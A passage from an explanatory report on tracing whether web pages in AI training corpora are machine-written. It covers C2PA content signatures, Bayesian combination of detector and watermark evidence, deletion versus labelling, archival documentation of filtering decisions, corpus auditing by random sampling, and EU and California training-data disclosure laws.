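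- whether the page had no record, a valid one, or one that failed, and why it failed
- the signer, the certificate and the version of the trust list
- the timestamp, the listed actions and any AI label
- hashes of the stored response and of the extracted text, with the version of the extraction software

"No record" and "failed" need separate values, since an unsigned page and a broken signature mean different things.

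The builder should verify records soon after the crawl, because a certificate without a timestamp will expire. A linked record may disappear from the newspaper's server, so the crawler should download it with the page. The builder can also keep the original records. At 5 kilobytes each, a billion of them would take up 5 terabytes.

When removing duplicates, the builder should keep the signed copy or attach its verification result to the whole group of duplicates. However, the result applies only to the signed page, and a near-copy may contain a changed sentence.

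Anyone who receives only the corpus has to trust the builder's field, much as C2PA's readers have to trust the stored check of an ingredient. The builder can sign the table of results to guard against later changes. An auditor can then draw a sample, find the original responses in the crawl and repeat the verification.

### Signing human work or marking machine work

Some people want writers to sign human work, so that people building training datasets could look for trustworthy pages instead of trying to detect machine-written ones. Every writer would have to sign their work, whereas marking machine output would require work only from the companies that run the models.

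The cost would fall unevenly. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the standard has no licence fee, but a product must pass an evaluation and its maker must sign a legal agreement before it can get a certificate from an authority on the trust list. The authorities set their own prices. A large newspaper can afford this, but a blogger depends on the blogging platform, and free software for making records doesn't come with a trusted certificate.

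Privacy is a harder problem, because historians want to know who a witness was, which an anonymous witness needs to hide. C2PA leaves names out of its core standard to protect privacy. Its explainer describes a human rights defender who films police violence, and an organisation that removes the defender's details from the footage before it is used as evidence. But without a name, a signature on written testimony adds little beyond a date and a guarantee that the text hasn't been altered. A genuine whistleblower at a delivery company would have as much reason as the Reddit hoaxer to leave a post unsigned.

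In the explainer, C2PA also asks whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and answers "Maybe." It goes on to say that it does not intend to create a two-tier system and that nobody should judge a file by the absence of a record alone. That advice will become harder to follow if signing spreads. If writers sign a share *h* of human pages as human work, and a share *m* of machine-written pages falsely carries the same kind of signature, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a page is human by

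(1 − *h*) / (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 1 percent, the factor is 0.96 when writers sign 5 percent of human pages, about 0.5 when they sign 50 percent, and about 0.1 when they sign 90 percent. The unsigned human pages would come disproportionately from people who were poor, anonymous or using old software. Every page from before the standard existed would also be unsigned, though an early capture date can show that many of those are human-written.

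Marking machine output seems a better general rule than signing human text, even though many models leave no mark. Human writers don't have to do anything, and a signature can't prove that a person wrote a text. Signing makes more sense for courts, patent offices and newspapers, whose readers mainly want to know that the institution issued a document and that nobody has altered it. A signature can show both, even if a model drafted the text, provided the certificate or an extension names the institution. A builder who stores signatures should treat the origin of an unsigned page as unknown, and not use the missing signature to filter pages.

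Adoption figures combine all media. In February, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, but it didn't report how many publishers sign articles. Builders could measure this by searching the page code in one Common Crawl snapshot for the script and link elements, which have fixed names. They could then verify a sample to see how many of the signatures still work.

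### The call to libraries, archives and museums

Institutions that preserve documents also struggle to keep records attached to them. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that an archive's account of an item's history "does not travel well". The account stays accurate in the archive's own system, but websites and social media platforms often strip it when they copy the item, so it is missing where people most need it.

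A group of practitioners led by the Library of Congress published their report in February 2026. It calls on libraries, archives and museums to fund research, collaborate, press technology companies for open standards, and share results quickly, including through less formal channels than journals. It takes no position on using AI and rejects the idea that one standard or institution can solve the problem. The group also works directly on C2PA. It has collected user stories and started to develop ways of describing preservation work in C2PA's action assertions (Library of Congress, 2025).

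Two projects in the report resemble a shared register. Between 2017 and 2019, the British project ARCHANGEL stored hashes of archival records on a blockchain maintained by several institutions, so that no single archive could quietly alter an entry. The team limited its video test to 256 minutes because of the blockchain's block size, and each institution needed staff and equipment to run the system. Starling Lab, which Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation run jointly, combines registration with C2PA. The recording device signs each file at creation, and the lab then registers the file on a blockchain. One of the lab's aims is to preserve 56,000 testimonies of Holocaust survivors.

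These institutions may have some influence over training data. In a May 2026 keynote, published as Encoding the Past's *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), Sternfeld said that leading technology companies were quietly offering to improve access to collections in exchange for permission to train models on them. A library that accepts such an offer could require the company to keep the provenance field with every text.

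## Combining the evidence: a procedure for corpus builders and auditors

A library that insists on a provenance field still has to decide what to write in it. Most pages have no signed record to copy, only a few signs of very different strength. Bayes' rule combines them. The builder starts with the odds that a page of this kind is machine-written and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each sign, which is how many times as common the sign is on machine-written pages as on human ones:

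odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*).

### One flag on three pages

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A flag is then 90 times as common on machine-written pages as on human-written ones, so its ratio is 90. The ratio for an unflagged page is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. In the table, the starting shares for 2026 are estimates by Visokay and colleagues, and the 0.5 percent for 2019 is an assumption.

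| | .com page, 2026 | .gov page, 2026 | Page captured in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written before testing | 29.5% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Odds before testing | 0.42 | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| Probability after a flag | 97% | 85% | 31% |
| Probability if unflagged | 4% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Human pages flagged per 100 machine-written pages flagged | 3 | 18 | 221 |

The result for 2019 depends heavily on the assumed share of machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues fitted a model that puts the 2019 share between 0.8 and 4.9 percent, depending on how well linked a site is. At those shares, a flag would be right 42 to 82 percent of the time. But the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 early pages. If the true share was that low, a flag would be right about 1 percent of the time. A builder shouldn't delete a 2019 page because of one flag.

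The ratio also varies. On old English-only .com pages, the open Pangram detector had a false-positive rate of 5.2 percent. At that rate, with the same sensitivity, the ratio falls from 90 to 17, and the .com page's probability falls from 97 to 88 percent.

A builder who keeps the detector's score can get more accurate estimates by using a separate ratio for each score band instead of one ratio for every flagged page. Suppose 60 percent of machine-written pages and 0.1 percent of human ones score above 0.99, while 30 percent and 0.9 percent score between the cut-off and 0.99. The ratios are then 600 for the higher band and 33 for the lower one. A .gov page is 97 percent likely to be machine-written if it scores in the higher band and 67 percent likely if it scores in the lower one.

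### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying is only correct if the signs are independent among human pages and also among machine-written ones. A watermark and a detector's flag are nearly independent. A human page sets off a watermark test when its words happen to match a secret key, which has little to do with whether its style resembles a model's and sets off a detector. Suppose a provider's mark is readable on 2 percent of machine-written pages, and a strict test finds it by chance on one human page in 90,000. Finding the mark multiplies the odds that a page is machine-written by 1,800, while not finding it multiplies them by 0.98, which is hardly worth recording.

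Chatbot leftovers, such as introductory remarks, are an example of signs that do share a cause. Dingfelder and Riess's classifier, which had learned from such leftovers, flagged 492 of the 560 human texts that began with one. If the builder has already counted a page's leftover phrase, a flag from that classifier therefore multiplies the odds by at most 560/492, or 1.14.

Two detectors can also make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 only to check error rates, because its errors were too closely tied to the open Pangram's for it to count as an independent reading. If two detectors each had a ratio of 90 and were independent, two flags would raise the probability that the 2019 page is machine-written from 0.5 to 98 percent. But if the second detector also flags half of the human pages that fooled the first, and 95 percent of the machine-written pages that the first caught,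 the second flag's ratio is only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and the probability reaches only 46 percent. A builder can measure this overlap by running the second detector on old pages that the first one wrongly flagged.

The same problem can affect the starting odds. Pages on .gov sites are machine-written less often than average, and so are pages on well-linked sites. But many .gov sites are well linked, so lowering the odds once for each trait would count some of the same evidence twice. The builder should use an estimate for sites with both traits if there is one, and otherwise adjust for only one of them.

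### An order of work

The steps below use an imaginary page on a small .com site as an example. The page is a resident's account of an earthquake, with a printed date of 12 May 2019.

1. Keep the raw capture. The builder stores the server's full response and its hash before any software extracts the text, because the later steps may need the links and hidden fields.
2. Verify marks and signatures on that capture. This page has no signed record, and the detectors to which the builder has access find no watermark. The odds barely move.
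3. Bound the date. The earliest capture in any archive is from March 2024, so only the page itself supports the 2019 date.
4. Trace copies. The account mentions a stopped church clock and a dog that refused to go indoors. The builder finds both details in a newspaper interview that an archive captured in May 2019, and concludes that the page is a rewrite of the interview.
5. Score the wording. The detector flags the page. With the 2019 starting share, the flag would give 31 percent. But 7 percent of .com pages were machine-written in early 2024, by the estimate of Visokay and colleagues, and starting from there gives 87 percent.
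6. Record the judgment and the reasons for it. The wording is probably a model's, the information comes from a resident through a newspaper, and the printed date has no outside support.

Old training sets can help with the third step. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) point out in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that a pretraining set may hold the only surviving copy of a page that someone later edited or deleted. C4 comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and so many people have copied it that it is unlikely to disappear. Finding a page's text in C4 therefore shows that the text existed by that month, though its absence means little because C4's makers filtered out a great deal. Checking the earthquake account, dated May 2019, would require a slightly later set.

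Dating pages before scoring them also saves money. If a corpus draws evenly on crawls from 2019 to 2026, about half of its pages predate ChatGPT. In a corpus of a billion pages, leaving those unscored halves the cost of running the detector and, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, avoids about five million false flags. Software can do most of the steps for every page, but tracing a story by its details takes a person's time, so it makes sense only for important claims and for samples.

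The last step, documenting the decision, is easy to skimp on. In *Positioning paradata*, Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh observe that archivists are used to documenting what people do, and that AI tools are often opaque. They call documentation of such a process "paradata". A detector gives a score without usable reasons, so the record should include the detector's version, the cut-off, the ratio and starting odds the builder used, and the name of whoever made the decision. If someone later finds that the false-positive rate was 5 percent instead of 1 percent, they can recalculate the result without starting again.

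### Delete, down-weight or label

The right response to an 85 percent probability depends on what each mistake costs. If losing a human page is *c* times as bad as keeping a machine-written one, deletion pays only when the probability of machine authorship is above

*c* / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 9, the threshold is 90 percent. The builder would delete the flagged .com page and keep the flagged .gov page, even though the detector gave the same result for both. For a corpus of mathematics exercises, *c* might be close to 1, or origin might not matter at all. For a collection of eyewitness accounts, keeping an invented account and deleting a real one are both much worse.

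Down-weighting means using some pages less often in training. In 10,000 .gov pages, the detector would flag about 522 machine-written pages and 94 human ones. Deleting the flagged pages would remove all 94 human ones. Giving every flagged page a weight of 0.15 keeps the equivalent of 14 human pages and 78 machine-written ones. The proportions among the flagged pages don't change, because the builder can't tell which are which. But every page stays in the corpus, which helps if one of them is the only account of a village festival.

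Labelling keeps every page and stores the probability and the evidence beside it. This takes extra storage and doesn't help users who ignore the labels. A wrong label can also lead to more wrong labels. If a detector's developers later use pages wrongly labelled "human" as comparison samples, they repeat the mistake of the handwriting experts who compared the Hitler Diaries with other forgeries. A field with a probability and a detector version is less likely to mislead them than a bare "human" or "machine".

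An average error rate can hide which writers lose the most pages to deletion. Suppose a corpus contains a million human pages, 20,000 of them by people writing in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 10 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Deleting every flagged page removes 11,800 human pages, only 1.2 percent of the total, but 10 percent of the pages by second-language writers. The flag's likelihood ratio for their pages is also 9 instead of 90, so the builder's stated probabilities are wrong for them. Writers who use a model to correct their English may lose more, because a detector could correctly flag the model's wording and the builder would still delete the writer's knowledge along with it.

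This has already happened with other filters. C4's makers removed every document that contained any word from a list of "bad words". Desai and colleagues describe a later investigation, which found that this filter did not effectively remove harmful language. It also removed a disproportionate amount of text mentioning sexual minorities, and more African American and Hispanic-aligned English than White-aligned English. Filters that score "quality" by resemblance to approved sources have selected against writers from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

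A filter's effect on the model is also hard to predict. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) describes 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained from scratch. Filtering for quality and toxicity involved a trade-off between scores on standard tests and the risk of toxic output, and the kind of text didn't predict the effects of different filters. The study didn't test filters for machine authorship, but its results are a good reason to try such a filter on small models before applying it to a whole corpus.

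Labelling seems the best default for a stored corpus, with deletion or down-weighting left until someone trains a model for a particular purpose. The exception is a corpus defined by a cutoff, such as one that must contain nothing written after 1930. Removing data is much harder once a model has been trained on it. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) notes that methods for making a trained model "unlearn" data often remove it only partly or damage the model in other ways.

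### What archives record about their choices

Archivists have always had to discard material, and they record their reasons. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) proposed that machine learning should do the same. They contrast "laissez-faire" collection, such as crawling whatever is available, with the "interventionist" practice of archives, and recommend keeping records of the material builders add to a dataset or remove from it.

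Their example is the Hoover Archives in California, whose archivists they interviewed. A mission statement defines the subjects the archive cares about. A collection policy then specifies what to collect, what to leave out and where to look. Archivists appraise each possible acquisition for its rarity, the authenticity of its provenance and its future value. Finally, they process it by folder or document and may still discard private or irrelevant items. Committees handle the mission statement and collection policy, and professional staff handle appraisal and processing.

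Most corpus builders have an equivalent of the final level, since their filters reject individual pages, but they often have little above it. The missing mission statement matters for machine-written text because it would determine *c*. Builders can't judge how bad it is to keep an invented witness's account until they decide whether the corpus should contain witness accounts.

Jo and Gebru apply the scheme to WebText, the eight million documents on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. It didn't document whether it had selected particular sections of Reddit, or on what days and at what times it had collected the links. OpenAI used the votes as a sign of quality, but they are poor evidence of origin, since the delivery-app hoax received 86,000 upvotes.

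Jo and Gebru accept the objection that full-time staff and thorough documentation are expensive for datasets far larger than most archives. Careful selection also gives the selectors more power. Committees can't appraise a billion pages one by one, but they could appraise the rules, the largest sites and a random sample of what the rules reject.

Desai and colleagues extended the comparison by treating pretraining sets as informal archives, which shape what later users can find out, whether or not anyone intended it. They want documentation to cover how and why builders excluded material as well as what they kept. Their history of WebText shows why these records need to accompany the data as others replicate and reuse it. OpenAI never released WebText, but others made a replica called OpenWebText, which went into The Pile, a larger set used to train many models. The Pile's creators withdrew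 it after a copyright complaint, but people still use it. A mistake in WebText could have passed into all of these, and nobody working with the later sets could have looked up the original decision.

One such record, *vitweb rejects*, appeared in August 2026. It is a public log of pages that a crawler for a Vietnamese corpus fetched, or tried to fetch, but didn't keep. It has about 25 million rows, some of them duplicates. Each row gives the stage at which the crawler rejected the page, the reason and the measurements behind it. In one small run that started from twelve news sites, the crawler kept 148 pages and rejected 1,016. It rejected 455 because the sites' instructions to crawlers excluded them, 233 because of their language and 101 because they were too short.

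Anyone who thinks the length rule was too strict can choose another threshold and count the pages it would restore. The same design would work for a detector if each row held the detector's score and version. A builder who learned that version 3 had misjudged Zimbabwean fiction could then find every story it had removed. The log takes 4.6 gigabytes, or less than 200 bytes per row, so a log of a billion rejections would fit on an ordinary laptop.

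The log contains no page text, because many reasons for rejecting a page are also reasons not to republish it. Restoring a page means fetching it again, and by then it may have changed or vanished. According to Kili Technology's *FineWeb2 dataset guide*, the multilingual corpus FineWeb2 does publish the text its filters removed, in a separate subset for each language. That makes pages easier to restore but puts the rejected text back into circulation. A builder who keeps raw captures privately and publishes only the log gets most of the benefit of both approaches, as long as each row has a hash that identifies the matching capture.

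### Three kinds of access for an auditor

With full access, an auditor can repeat the builder's work. The auditor draws pages at random from the finished corpus, finds their raw captures, runs the same extraction software and compares the results. Sampling the rejection log in the same way shows what the filters removed. The auditor can also run a few hundred pages of known origin through the system and record which ones reach the finished corpus, which measures the filters' error rates without relying on the builder's figures. To estimate how much machine-written text a model was trained on, the auditor should sample by token instead of by page, because longer pages contribute more tokens.

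An auditor who receives only samples has to consider whether the provider handpicked them, and hashes can help. The provider first publishes a timestamped hash of the whole corpus, built from pairs of hashes as described earlier. The auditor then picks page numbers at random, and the provider hands over those pages with the 30 or so hashes that connect each one to the published hash. This stops the provider from replacing an awkward page with a clean one. However, the provider could still have published the hash of a tidier corpus than the one used for training, and ruling that out requires access to the training records.

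If none of the sampled pages turns out to be machine-written, a simple rule limits how many there can be in the corpus. When a share *p* of the pages is machine-written, *n* random pages contain none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

So with 95 percent confidence, the true share is no higher than 3/*n*.

| Pages checked, none machine-written | Highest plausible share | In a corpus of a billion pages |
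|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |

The rule of three requires a random sample and a reliable check. If the check catches only 72 percent of machine-written pages, finding none in 300 pages puts the upper limit on their share at 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. Pages from the same site are often alike, so 3,000 pages from 30 sites provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones. If one page in a sample of *n* is confirmed as machine-written, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

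A detector alone is not a good enough check. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would flag about three of 300 human pages, and the auditor would need other evidence to clear them. Early captures can clear old pages, but many recent pages will stay undecided. If 20 of the 300 are undecided, the auditor has to report that up to 7 percent of the sample may be machine-written. The rule is therefore most useful for corpora that are supposed to be clean and come with good dates. For an ordinary 2026 crawl, which certainly contains some machine-written pages, estimating their share and correcting for the detector's errors works better. With a perfect check, a random sample of 1,000 pages would measure a share of 24 percent to within about 2.6 points.

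An auditor who has access only to the model can sometimes show that its training data included a certain kind of text, but not how much of it. If the model gives accurate details of events after its supposed cutoff, it was trained on later text. A trace of a provider's watermark in its output suggests that it was trained on that provider's output. Some models also reproduce passages of their training data. Desai and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, who got GPT-2 to produce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Sequences that appeared there many times were more likely to be reproduced, so text extracted this way is a badly skewed sample of the corpus.

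Style is even harder to trace. A model that writes like a chatbot may have learned to do so from unlabelled web pages, from synthetic text its developer made on purpose, or from later training on how to answer questions. Failing to find something also proves little, because a model may retain only a small part of its training data, as the 1913 model did. The 3/*n* rule has no equivalent for a model's answers, because they aren't random draws from its corpus.

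### What the law makes developers disclose

Outsiders who can't inspect a corpus depend on what its developer publishes. In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

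The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to name the large public datasets it used, give the crawlers' names and the months in which they collected data, and list the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider reports the amount of text as under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion.

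The template's section on synthetic data covers only data that the provider generated with another AI model, or had others generate, for training. It doesn't cover pages that other people wrote with a chatbot and a crawler later collected. The template also doesn't require the exact mix of sources. A provider can therefore complete every section truthfully without revealing, or even knowing, what share of its web text is machine-written.

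California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary of the datasets" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026) that addresses twelve topics. These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). A developer can describe a dataset at this level of detail without estimating how much of it is machine-written.

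The California law may not survive in its present form. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, arguing that it violates constitutional protections, including those for speech and property. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes that the judge ruled only that xAI had failed to show it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision before the end of the year, and Lawfare expects the case to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

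An auditor could still get a rough figure from a European summary by sampling the listed domains' pages from public crawls made in the stated months and running a detector with the usual corrections. The estimate would describe the largest sources before the provider filtered them. It would miss the other 90 percent of domains, which probably include most of the small sites where machine writing is most common, and it couldn't show how often the model was trained on each page. The provider could produce a much better figure by checking a few thousand random pages of the finished corpus, but neither law requires it.
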